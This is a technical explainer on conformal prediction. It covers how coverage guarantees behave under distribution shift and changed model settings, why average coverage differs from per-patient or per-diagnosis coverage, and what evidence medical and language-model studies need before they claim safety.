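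The check finds mistakes that affect the calibration and test sets differently, such as calibrating on cases the model trained on but testing on new ones, or removing unanswerable questions from the calibration set alone. It misses mistakes that affect both sets equally, such as wrong labels or a memorised benchmark.

An average well above the theoretical value also needs explaining. ConU's coverage of up to 100% at a 90% target may be partly due to leaving out empty sets. Ties may also contribute, since questions on which all ten sampled answers agree tend to get the same score. In either case, the extra coverage doesn't mean the system is safer than its target.

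Split averages are also useful for comparing set sizes, which do depend on the model. If two scoring methods both have 90% coverage on the same splits, but one returns 1.8 labels on average and the other 2.6, the first is more informative on that dataset. Angelopoulos and Bates caution that the method with the smallest average set isn't necessarily the best, because sets should be small for easy cases and large for hard ones. Empty sets, like those in the blood-cell study, also lower the average. A comparison should therefore include the whole distribution of sizes, with empty sets counted separately.

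Researchers can measure the coverage of a finished system by calibrating it once and testing it on cases not used to choose the threshold. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) sets aside an "audit" split for this purpose. If the prediction sets contain the correct answer in 455 of 500 independent audit cases, the estimated coverage is 91%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. This estimate describes the system people will use, but it applies to future cases only if they resemble the audit cases. An audit split taken from a shuffled benchmark can't test that assumption, but one made up of recent patients from the hospital where the system will be used comes much closer to doing so.

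## Checking the step from benchmark to real use

Shuffling a benchmark makes its cases exchangeable with each other, but not with those of future patients. For a finished product, claiming exchangeability requires evidence about the cases people will bring to it and how the system will run. Results on ConU's exam questions, for example, aren't enough to establish whether a doctor's questions would get similar nonconformity scores. Useful evidence includes when and where the researchers collected the calibration cases, how they selected them, and which model version and settings they used.

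### How far coverage can fall

Take a system with a fixed threshold q. Its coverage is the share of cases whose correct answer scores at or below q. If scores in real use have a different distribution from the calibration scores, coverage can change, but by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of scores:

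d = max over A of |P(calibration score is in A) − P(score in use is in A)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. "All scores up to q" is one of the sets that A can be, so coverage differs by at most d. This is true for every threshold, and therefore also on average over calibration sets. If new cases are independent of the calibration cases,

coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d

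Suppose 60% of calibration scores are low, 30% are medium and 10% are high, and the threshold lies between medium and high, so coverage is 90%. If a fifth of all cases move from low to high in real use, the distance is 0.2 and coverage falls to 70%, the lowest value the bound allows. If they move from low to medium instead, the distance is still 0.2, but coverage stays at 90%. The bound therefore gives the worst case for a shift of a given size.

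The bound rarely gives a usable number, because d is usually unknown. Nobody has the correct answers, and therefore the scores, for future cases. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about an earlier, more general bound of the same kind. Anyone with labelled cases from real use could count how often the prediction sets contained the correct answer, and would have little need for the bound.

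The bound shows that the risk comes from a change in the scores. Two groups of questions can look very different but get similar scores, in which case coverage barely changes. The same questions can also get different scores if the system runs differently, and this can change coverage.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

In SConU, Wang and colleagues calibrated the model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, and tested it on 13 other subjects. They set a target error rate of 28%, but the actual rate was higher in most subjects and reached 83% in mathematics. The distance between the psychology and mathematics scores must therefore have been at least about 0.55, the difference between the mathematics error rate and the target.

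This probably happened because the model was good at psychology. Its correct answers there got low nonconformity scores, which made the threshold strict, and few correct answers in mathematics met it. Many prediction sets in the other subjects were empty. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, did better but had the same problem. When the threshold was calibrated on biology with a target error rate of 20%, the model's error rate in chemistry was 56%.

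Lin and colleagues tested 16 language models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects from the older benchmark MMLU, with a 90% coverage target. Every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%. For several models, the median pair was also below 90%, but this is weaker evidence because nearly half the results would fall slightly short even if the subjects were exchangeable.

These tests are deliberately harsh, since few people would calibrate a mathematics tutor on psychology questions. But a general chatbot gets questions on every subject, in changing proportions, so a single threshold could work badly for some subjects.

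### Changing only how the model runs

Coverage can fall even when the questions stay the same. A company may run a language model at lower numerical precision to save memory, or change its temperature, which controls how much probability goes to the model's top choices. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how such changes affect prediction sets. They ran eight small models in twelve settings, three precision levels combined with four temperatures. In their main test, they calibrated at each of the twelve settings in turn but always deployed the model at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

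The target was 90%, and each figure is an average over the eight models:

| Dataset | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

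The 50.8% averages each model's worst case. The lowest figure for a single model was 44.3%.

A question with two options shows how temperature can have this effect. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 75% and the right one 25%, so the right answer's nonconformity score is 0.75. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, so the right answer's probability falls to 10% and its score rises to 0.90. With a threshold of 0.8, the prediction set would include the right answer at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5, although the model ranks the two answers in the same order at both temperatures.

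When the model's first choice is correct, a lower temperature reduces the score instead. This may explain why some mismatches raised coverage. Qwen2.5-7B usually chose the right topic on DBPedia-14, and its coverage rose from 90.8% to an average of 94.6% when the settings differed. On MobileActions, most models' coverage hardly changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory to predict which changes will do harm, so a developer has to test each one.

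Their averages also don't separate the effect of temperature from that of precision. Of the eleven mismatched settings, three differed from the one in use only in temperature, two only in precision and six in both. Larger models may also respond differently. Still, a coverage figure for a language model needs to come with the settings that produced it, and a guarantee may lapse if the company hosting the model changes them.

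### Moving to other patients

When a medical system moves to another hospital, the patients are different, and often the equipment and records are too. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, five models learned to recognise chronic kidney disease from 400 patient records from a hospital in Vellore, India. With a 90% target, their coverage was between 80% and 98% on held-out patients from the same dataset, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

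The author reasonably calls the Boston data a stress test. The records come from a small demonstration dataset intended for workshops. They lack seven of the 24 measurements that the models use, so the author filled these in with typical values from the Indian patients. The disease was also much less common in the Boston data, at 24% of patients compared with 62.5% of the Indian patients, and the Boston labels came from a formula for kidney function.

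All five models had ranked the Indian patients perfectly, but their rankings of the Boston patients were close to chance. One model, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient a single label and had coverage of 23.7%. That is the share of those patients who had the disease, so labelling everyone as ill would have given the same coverage. The study shows how badly coverage can fail, but it is weak evidence of how much coverage usually falls from one hospital to another.

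A pancreatic cancer study is closer to ordinary practice. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 140 tumours to tell two molecular subtypes apart, then tested them on 150 tumours from another collection. The models still separated the subtypes well, but with a 95% target, three of the four conformal methods had coverage of about 85% and the fourth had 78%. One of the three, a weighted method designed to correct for shift, had 84.7% coverage, the same as the unweighted version.

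The authors attribute the shortfall to a failure of exchangeability, which is plausible, but the calibration set had only nine tumours of the rarer subtype. The standard and weighted methods set a separate threshold for each subtype. By the usual formula, nine cases are too few for a 95% target, so every prediction set would have to include that subtype. Yet the sets held fewer than one label on average, so the software seems to have used a finite threshold anyway, which could explain part of the shortfall.

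Results with a larger calibration set, which had 30 tumours of the rarer subtype, are therefore more informative. Coverage was 93.3% at the 95% target, 82.0% at the 90% target and 76.7% at the 80% target. The samples are still small, so chance could explain some of these gaps, but the 82.0% in particular suggests that the two collections differed.

### Filtered text and altered images

For claim filtering, Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of shift. In the first, they set the cut-off using 50 responses from GPT-4, then applied the filter to responses from the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of responses without a false claim could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims and didn't meet it consistently with other models. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, while a language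 model labelled the rest, so the difference in labelling may explain part of the drop.

In the second test, they replaced up to half the claims in the test responses with plausible falsehoods, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding falsehoods to the calibration data restored factuality to the target only if enough were added. When a quarter of the test claims were false replacements but only 10% of the calibration claims were, factuality stayed far below the target, so a developer using this fix would have to know roughly how many falsehoods to expect.

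Coverage doesn't always fall this far. Jessica Hullman describes a study from her lab in which people labelled photographs with help from a vision model. Some of the images had been altered so that they no longer resembled the model's training data. The prediction sets had a 95% coverage target. Their coverage stayed above 80% across all the altered images, while the model's ten most likely labels included the right one for only 70%. On the altered images that participants saw, the sets' coverage was 95%.

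The sets kept most of their coverage because they grew, from an average of about 11 labels to 17 for easy images and from 30 to 61 for hard ones. When a model is less confident about an altered image, it spreads its probability over more labels, so more of them meet the threshold. This is an advantage over a list of fixed length, but it depends on the model's confidence falling. Hullman doubts that people could predict well when coverage will degrade this gently. Even in this case, a fall in coverage from 95% to just above 80% would mean almost four times as many misses.

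### Repairs and their assumptions

Several methods are designed to keep coverage close to the target when the data or the system changes. Each relies on another assumption in place of exchangeability between the original calibration cases and new cases.

| Repair | What has to be true instead | What one can test |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the calibration cases | Similar inputs have the same distribution of correct answers in both populations, and the weights are right | Whether the weighted calibration inputs resemble the new ones |
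| A threshold that covers several settings | The system runs in one of the calibrated settings, and the cases haven't changed | Which setting the system is running in |
| Screening out unusual cases | The cases that pass have scores like those of the calibration cases | The share of cases the screen rejects |
| Labelling new cases | The newly labelled cases are exchangeable with future ones | How people chose the cases, and coverage on a further labelled sample |

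**Reweighting** the calibration cases can correct for a different mix of cases at a new clinic. Suppose 80% of calibration cases are routine and 20% are emergencies, but the clinic sees equal numbers of each. When the method computes the threshold, each emergency then counts 2.5 times (50/20) and each routine case 0.625 times (50/80). If coverage was 95% for routine cases and 70% for emergencies, the old threshold's overall coverage would fall from 90% to 82.5% at the new clinic. The reweighted threshold is looser to make up the difference. It is also less precise, because with these weights 1,000 calibration cases give about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

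Free text has no such simple categories. Lin and colleagues convert each question into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then train a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. Calibration questions that the classifier mistakes for new ones get more weight. The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. It raised median coverage for all 16 models, with the largest gains for the subject pairs where the standard method did worst. The sets grew only modestly.

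The paper says its method "preserves rigorous statistical guarantees", but its theorem guarantees only the target level minus a term that depends on total variation distances. Without labels, the size of that term remains unknown. The paper also warns readers not to take larger sets as a sign that the model has become reliable.

Reweighting by input can't correct for changed settings like those Doula and Mühlhäuser tested, because the questions stay the same and every weight would be 1. It also can't help if similar patients have different diagnoses at the two hospitals, perhaps because the doctors apply different criteria.

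A developer who doesn't know which setting the system will run in can calibrate in each possible setting and use the largest threshold. The prediction set then contains every answer that the threshold for the actual setting would have included, so coverage is at least the target in each setting used for calibration. On MMLU-Pro, this restored coverage to about 90% or more for all eight models, and the average set had 7.5 answers, compared with 7.1 after calibration in the actual setting. The sets grew more elsewhere. For Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, they went from 3.5 topics to 6.0.

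Pooling the calibration cases from all the settings is less safe. It gives the target coverage on average if the settings occur in the same proportions in real use as in calibration, but coverage in a single setting can be lower. On MMLU-Pro, coverage with a pooled threshold was only 68.6% when the system always ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Neither method's guarantee extends to settings missing from the calibration data or to new kinds of questions.

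**Screening out unusual cases.** With calibration on psychology, SConU's screen for unusually uncertain questions reduced the error rate in mathematics from 83% to 15%. This improvement is less impressive because the system can have answered at most 20% of the mathematics questions, assuming that screening left the prediction sets unchanged. Only 17% of all the mathematics questions had a set containing the correct answer, and these had to make up 85% of the questions answered (0.17/0.85 = 0.20).

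A system calibrated on psychology may well be right to decline most mathematics questions, but "15% error" would mislead anyone who expected it to answer them. Wang and colleagues also set the screen's cut-off equal to the target error rate, so with a 28% target the system could decline up to 28% of exchangeable questions.

The screen assumes that harmful shifts make the model visibly uncertain. The paper acknowledges that two questions can have equally uncertain answers when the model is mostly right about one and mostly wrong about the other. A second version, SConU-Pro, tries to allow for this by counting a calibration question in the comparison only if its own prediction set contained the correct answer. This makes the screen stricter, but it still can't catch confident mistakes.

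The most direct fix is to label a sample of cases from the place where the system will run. One can use the sample to measure the existing threshold's coverage or to compute a new threshold, though testing a new threshold takes other labelled cases. Yasar and colleagues recalibrated on part of the second tumour collection, including 37 tumours of the rarer subtype. Coverage on the remaining tumours averaged 98.4% at the 95% target. Meeting the target was expected, because they split the collection at random.

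At the higher target, about 61% of cases had no single answer and would have gone to a specialist. At the 80% target, coverage was 89.3% and only 7% of cases needed referral. A hospital might prefer the lower target, but it could then guarantee only 80% coverage.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) also use new labels to train a small "audit" model that predicts when the old model will be wrong. They train it on half the new cases and calibrate on the other half. If the old model diagnoses a disease and the audit model gives that diagnosis a 60% chance of being right, the combined system assigns 60% to the disease and 40% to its absence. Prediction sets can then grow where the old model has become unreliable.

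This method makes no assumption about how the population changed, and average coverage holds even if the audit model is poor. But the labelled cases must be exchangeable with future ones. If a hospital labels only the patients who had a biopsy, the result applies to patients like them. The result can also go out of date, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of fraud, where criminals keep changing their methods to avoid detection.

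### What a test for shift can show

A developer can test whether new cases differ from the calibration cases, but a passed test doesn't prove that the cases are exchangeable. The test may have used too few cases or compared the wrong properties of them.

The simplest tests compare inputs and need no labels. In the pancreatic cancer study, a classifier using a standard set of genes for telling the subtypes apart did little better than chance at identifying which collection a tumour came from. The collection explained 1% of the variation in those genes, while the subtype explained 33%. The two collections looked very similar by this measure, yet coverage was 82% against a 90% target, even with the larger calibration set. In the lymphoma experiment by Papangelou and colleagues, a test did detect a difference between the datasets, but coverage stayed above its target, so detecting a shift does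 not show whether it does any harm.

One can also monitor the system's outputs, which would have revealed the change of settings on MMLU-Pro because the average set shrank from 7.1 answers to 4.0. A rising share of declined questions is another warning sign. If SConU's screen at the 28% level rejected half of all new questions, the new questions would almost certainly differ from the calibration set.

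The kidney-disease study shows how monitoring only the size of the prediction sets can fail. One of its models, a naive Bayes classifier, returned an average of 1.00 labels per patient on the Indian data and 0.99 on the Boston data, but its coverage fell from 98.4% to 24.7%.

Detecting that fall in coverage required knowing the correct diagnoses. A random sample of labelled cases from real use tests coverage directly, whatever the cause of the shift, but a small sample can miss a moderate fall. If a system's coverage has dropped from 90% to 85%, its prediction sets will still include the correct diagnosis in at least 45 of 50 cases about a fifth of the time.

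## Checking claims about individual patients and safe decisions

Even when coverage holds in the hospital that uses a system, it is an average over that hospital's patients. It doesn't establish that the same rate applies to an individual patient or that decisions based on the prediction sets are safe, although medical papers often treat it as if it did. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

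### From the average to one patient

Suppose a system returns "benign", "cancer" or both for each of 1,000 patients with a lump, and the coverage target is 90%.

| True diagnosis | Patients | Sets containing the true diagnosis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 950 | 900 | 94.7% |
| Cancer | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

Overall coverage is above the target, but 30 of the 50 patients with cancer got a prediction set that left cancer out. Rare diagnoses are prone to being left out because common ones mostly determine the threshold.

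Bellotti and Zhao interpret a 95% prediction set containing diseases B and D as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". The lump example shows why this is wrong. If no set is empty, the 50 patients with benign lumps whose sets missed the true diagnosis must have got a set containing only "cancer". At most 20 patients with cancer got the same set, so it is right for at most 20 of 70 patients. The chance that a patient's set contains the true diagnosis is therefore 92% before the doctor looks at it, but at most 29% once the doctor sees that it contains only "cancer".

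The same inference can appear in a title. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* describes a multiple sclerosis model calibrated on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients. The study checked validity by comparing the observed error rate on test data with the chosen one. The two agreed closely, but both are averages over many visits. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, states that a clinical model must convey how much confidence a prediction warrants "for the individual patient". It then offers the coverage guarantee as the way to do this, much as the *Nature Medicine* commentary did.

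### Why no method can promise it for every patient

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. These ranges could have 95% coverage on average and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for everyone else. Patients would reasonably want 95% coverage among people with their own age, history and symptoms.

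Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee every patient a 1 − α chance that their prediction set contains the correct diagnosis. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that such a method would have to include each possible diagnosis at least 1 − α of the time, for almost any patient whose exact measurements are unlikely to recur. With nine tissue types and a 90% target, sets would contain at least 8.1 types on average, which is no better than the roughly eight produced by the random-noise score.

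Suppose a model uses age, blood pressure and a dozen laboratory values. No calibration patient has exactly the same combination as the new patient, so the data can't rule out that everyone with that combination has a rare disease. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every patient, whatever the distribution, must achieve it in that case too, so its prediction set must include the rare disease at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis.

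Further assumptions can avoid this problem. If the chance of a disease changes gradually with the measurements, patients with similar values provide evidence about this patient. Vovk also points to useful methods that assume a linear model with normally distributed errors. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption about biology that may be false. The problem also disappears if profiles repeat. A model that uses only three yes-or-no answers has eight possible profiles, and a hospital could calibrate each one separately.

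Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. This includes subgroups that nobody has thought of, defined by any combination of measurements. A crude way to get this guarantee is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of its members. The resulting prediction sets are usually very large, but Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better.

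A hospital can still look for uneven coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with a second model, trained to predict from a patient's features whether the prediction set will contain the right answer. If coverage were 90% for everyone, no such model could beat a constant forecast of 90%. Beating that forecast on cases the model wasn't trained on is therefore evidence that coverage varies, and the margin gives a lower limit on how much. In one simulated example, coverage differed from the target by at least 7.6 percentage points on average. If the second model doesn't beat the constant forecast, coverage may still vary in ways the model failed to learn.

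### Coverage by diagnosis or by group

A method can guarantee coverage for each diagnosis if it calibrates a separate threshold for each, as with the nine tissue types, because the rank argument then applies within each diagnosis. In the lump example, the cancer threshold would have to be loose enough that the sets include cancer for about 45 of the 50 patients who have it. Cancer would then also appear in the sets of more patients with benign lumps, perhaps 450 of the 950. Of the 495 sets that include cancer, only 45, or 9%, would belong to someone who has it. Coverage by diagnosis resembles a medical test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. It differs from the chance that a patient with a given result has the disease.

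Each diagnosis also needs enough calibration cases of its own, or it will appear in every set.

| Target for the diagnosis | Fewest cases for a finite threshold | Patients to label if 5% have the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 180 |
| 95% | 19 | 380 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,980 |

These are bare minimums. With nine cancers, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores, and the system's long-run cancer coverage has a 13% chance of being below 80%. Marques F. calculates that a hospital needs 90 cases for a 90% chance that long-run coverage will be within five points of a 90% target. If 5% of patients have the cancer, the hospital would need to label about 1,800 patients to find 90 cases.

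The same method works for groups named in advance, such as men under 25. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among the sufficiently common groups the patient belongs to. Combining categories quickly increases the amount of data needed. Seven skin conditions, two sexes and three age bands make 42 combinations, which would require 3,780 cases at 90 each, even if every combination were equally easy to find. The guarantee for each group is still an average over the patients in it.

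Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, ask whether so many labelled cases would be better used to improve the model. They might be if the model is poor, but a hospital that trains the model on all its melanoma cases has none left for measuring how often the system misses melanoma.

### Using set size to choose which cases to automate

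Mehrtens and colleagues tested conformal prediction on two medical image datasets. One had photographs of seven skin conditions. The other had small patches of tissue from five clinics, which the model sorted into tumour and normal. The five neural networks they trained on each dataset averaged 77.8% accuracy on skin and 97.6% on tissue. For each network, they then drew ten calibration sets of 500 skin images or 1,000 tissue patches.

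Average coverage matched the target on test images from the same source. On the skin images, however, coverage was below the target for six of the seven conditions, including melanoma. The average still matched because coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common and least dangerous condition.

When coverage differs between groups of patients, average coverage also depends on the mix of patients, so it can change at a new clinic with a different balance of routine and emergency cases. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage failed both when they changed the proportions of tumour and normal patches and when they tested on clinics left out of training. Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new clinics restored coverage.

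Their main warning for anyone planning to automate diagnosis concerns sets with a single label. It is tempting to let the system report these cases on its own and send the rest to a doctor. Mehrtens and colleagues call this an incorrect application of conformal prediction, and give as one example *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, a study of prostate biopsies. They illustrate the problem with two systems that both have 90% coverage on a yes-or-no diagnosis:

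| | Correct single label | Both labels | Wrong single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second system | 0% | 90% | 10% |

If a hospital automated each system's single-label cases, the first system would get 80 of 90 right (89%) and the second would get every one wrong.

Few real systems are like the second one. On the skin images, single-label sets contained the right answer more often than the target required. Mehrtens and colleagues credit this to the network's confidence scores, since one could simply accept the most confident predictions instead. They recommend selective classification, in which researchers use labelled cases to find a confidence cut-off above which accuracy reaches a chosen level, with a stated probability that it falls short. This method also needs many labelled cases. On the tissue patches, it could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000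 calibration patches than with 1,000.

Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee for single-label sets if it is calibrated on fresh cases that pass a rule fixed in advance, so the claim that it cannot provide any goes slightly too far. But if a paper reports only overall coverage, its method hasn't been calibrated this way.

Prediction sets are also less useful when there are few possible diagnoses. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets contained conditions of both kinds. Such a set can contain the correct diagnosis and still not help a doctor decide whether to operate.

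### Measuring harmful actions directly

A case counts as covered when its set contains the right diagnosis, but the set can still lead to the wrong action. If the set for a melanoma contains "melanoma" and "mole", one doctor might take a biopsy and another might ask the patient to come back in a year.

In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) therefore measure how often patients with a severe condition get a harmful action. For skin images, the harmful action is sending a patient with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, to routine follow-up. Their method chooses a prediction set and an action together, and penalizes actions that would be harmful if the patient turned out to be severely ill. It then tests coverage and the rate of harmful actions on separate labelled cases.

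On chest X-rays from people with and without COVID-19, the harmful action was to do nothing about an abnormal case. An earlier method that chose actions to limit the worst-case expected loss did nothing in 4.68% of severe cases, while the new method did nothing in 0.54%, averaged over ten calibration splits. The new method achieved this by choosing more cautious actions, which raised the average loss from 0.39 to 1.18 on a scale set with clinicians. Always choosing the safe action would have given a loss of 2.94. The result also depended heavily on that scale. When Li and Yu halved the loss assigned to harmful actions, the new method's rate rose to 3.05%.

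Li and Yu also show how many severe cases a safety claim needs. Their skin data had 42 squamous cell carcinomas for this test, and the system made no harmful errors on them. That doesn't show that the harmful error rate is below 5%, because a system with a 5% rate would still have a 12% chance of making no harmful errors on 42 cases. Li and Yu tested many candidate systems and claims at once, so they needed stronger evidence for each one, and their upper limit on the error rate for this cancer was 21.6%. They therefore didn't claim a rate below 5% for it, although the system met the 5% limit for the two skin cancers combined.

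A single system tested once would need 299 severe cases with no errors to support a 1% limit on its error rate with 95% confidence. Li and Yu tested many candidates, so after correcting for this they would have needed 1,233 severe cases for the X-rays, but they had 366. None of their three imaging tasks passed at 1%.

The prediction sets for skin images contained about six of the eight possible diagnoses on average, so they would have given a dermatologist very little information, but the action chosen from them was rarely harmful. Evidently, a prediction set can do well on one of coverage, usefulness to a reader and safety of the action while doing poorly on another.

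### Comparing prediction sets with experts' labels

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that prediction sets often include unlikely diagnoses. The study used cervical smears from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. Hagos and colleagues trained three neural networks to sort small image tiles into normal, low-grade changes, high-grade changes and artefacts such as smudges, and applied three conformal methods to each network. Four experts had each labelled all 438 test tiles, so the researchers could compare each prediction set with the set of labels the experts gave.

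With a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of tiles, depending on the network and method. They held 1.6 to 2.5 of the four labels on average. In an average set, 18% to 37% of the labels were ones that no expert had chosen. The sets also left out some labels that experts had chosen. Across all methods and targets, only about a third of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly.

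An exact match is a harsh standard, because agreement among the experts was only fair (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and a fifth expert might have chosen some of the "unlikely" labels. The sets were often about the right size. For 93% of tiles, the best combination of network and method produced a set whose size equalled the number of different labels the experts chose. A large set was therefore a reasonable sign that experts would disagree, but a poor guide to which diagnoses they would consider.

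Coverage was less dependable than the 95% results suggest. The simplest of the three methods covered only 68% to 71% of tiles when the target was 80%. The test tiles came from separate slides, and 9% of them (only 39 tiles) were high-grade, compared with 4% of the calibration tiles, so the two groups may not have been exchangeable. A system could have missed all 39 high-grade test tiles and still reached 91% coverage.

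The researchers also tested the networks on images of bone marrow, which the networks had not been trained on. The sets became larger for only one of the three networks, so a doctor couldn't rely on a large set as a warning that an image was unfamiliar.

### The case for prediction sets, and evidence from people who used them

A prediction set is similar to a differential diagnosis, the list of possible causes that doctors already work with. A set can suggest what to rule out, and an ambiguous one can prompt another test or a referral. The lung cancer study recommends closer monitoring or more biomarker tests for patients with ambiguous sets, and advises against changing treatment on that basis. This use is sensible and doesn't require the 95% to be a probability for that patient.

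Ruling out a disease has the strongest statistical support when coverage holds by diagnosis. In the earlier example with 90% cancer coverage, five of the 505 patients whose sets excluded cancer had the disease, so a set without cancer lowered the chance of cancer from 5% to 1%. A hospital would probably want a cancer target above 90%, which requires more calibration cases and puts cancer in more patients' sets. Choosing a cut-off on an ordinary test to reach a required sensitivity has much the same effect, but conformal prediction also accounts exactly for the finite number of calibration cases.

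Jessica Hullman's review, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), found only a "handful" of controlled studies on whether people decide better with prediction sets. One of them, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), was a preregistered randomised trial. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee, which supports letting the size of the set vary with the model's uncertainty.

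A larger experiment found that the benefit can be uneven. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people online for three tasks: naming someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and recognising emotion in a recorded voice. Some participants got no help, and others got one of three kinds of prediction set with about 90% coverage.

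The sets usually helped, but more with some groups than others. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people but only 8% for photographs of older people. The researchers then tried sets calibrated separately for each group, which many papers recommend as the fair choice. Coverage became more equal, but the gap in benefit widened in all three tasks. With these sets, the odds of a correct answer for photographs of older people were 9% lower than with no help, though this drop could be due to chance.

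This is probably because the method had to add more labels to the harder groups' sets to reach 90%, and people found long lists less helpful. Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead. That may suit tasks like theirs, where every wrong answer is equally bad. But a doctor who uses a set to rule out cancer needs it to include cancer whenever the patient has it, even if that makes the set long. A hospital would therefore have to measure both set size and how often the sets include cancer when it is present.

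None of the participants in this experiment was making a medical decision. Some studies of medical uses have replaced the doctor. In the preliminary experiments on X-ray findings in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), two language models took the doctor's place. The decision-maker, whether a model or a physician, saw only the findings that the conformal method had flagged as present, and so could not correct any that the method missed.

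There is also no agreed way to use a prediction set well. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that decision theory provides a way to act on a calibrated probability for each diagnosis, but does not define the best use of a prediction set. Two doctors could respond differently to the same list of diagnoses, and both could defend their choice.

### The study that each claim needs

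Evidence for one kind of claim can't stand in for evidence for another.

| Claim | Study that could support it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The sets contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, or 90% of cancers | A labelled sample of recent patients, with enough cancers | Coverage, overall and by diagnosis |
| The system diagnoses accurately | A comparison with an independent standard, such as biopsy, in the patients it is meant for | Sensitivity, specificity, and how many patients with a given set have the disease |
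| Doctors decide better with the sets | A randomised comparison of doctors with prediction sets, with the model's single best answer and with no help | Correct decisions, referrals and time taken |
| Patients do better | A trial in which the system affects the care of some patients and not others | Late diagnoses, unnecessary biopsies, complications and deaths |

Most of the medical studies described so far used stored data and belong in the first row. The prostate study acknowledges that it included no prospective validation, meaning a test on new patients as they arrive, yet it expects conformal prediction to be useful "to ensure patient safety". Li and Yu are more careful and write that their results do not measure patient outcomes or doctors' workload.

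Li and Yu also describe how a hospital could get from stored images to evidence about patients. Its clinicians would first decide which actions count as harmful and what rate of them is acceptable, then test the system on labelled local cases. Next, the system would run in silent mode, making recommendations for new patients without anyone acting on them. This would show how many patients it would refer and how often its actions would be wrong. Only a later study, with doctors supervising the system, could measure how often they override it, whether urgent cases are delayed and what happens to the patients.

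## Writing a claim that the evidence supports

Authors who know what their evidence supports still have to put it into words. The five parts of a full statement fit into one sentence pattern:

> For [cases included], [the output] [event], as judged by [source of the labels], at least [target level] of the time, averaged over [what varies], provided that [assumptions].

A measured result belongs in a separate sentence, with the number of cases, so that readers can distinguish it from what follows from the theorem.

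### Two claims rewritten

In ConU's abstract, Wang and colleagues report "strict control over the correctness coverage rate" in "general-purpose and medical scenarios". They then mention "trustworthy guarantees for practical open-ended NLG applications", where NLG means natural language generation. With the pattern, these claims become:

> For questions where at least one of ten sampled answers is correct, the prediction set contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new questions, and it assumes that calibration and new questions are exchangeable. An answer counts as correct if a DistilRoBERTa model gives it a similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference answer. In tests of seven language models on random splits of four question-answering datasets, two of them from medical exams, coverage was between 90.2% and 100%.

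| Original wording | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "strict control" | at least 90% of the time, averaged over calibration sets and new questions | The theorem bounds an average, and a single calibrated system can fall below it |
| "correctness" | a similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference answer | A program assigned the labels, and it can accept wrong answers |
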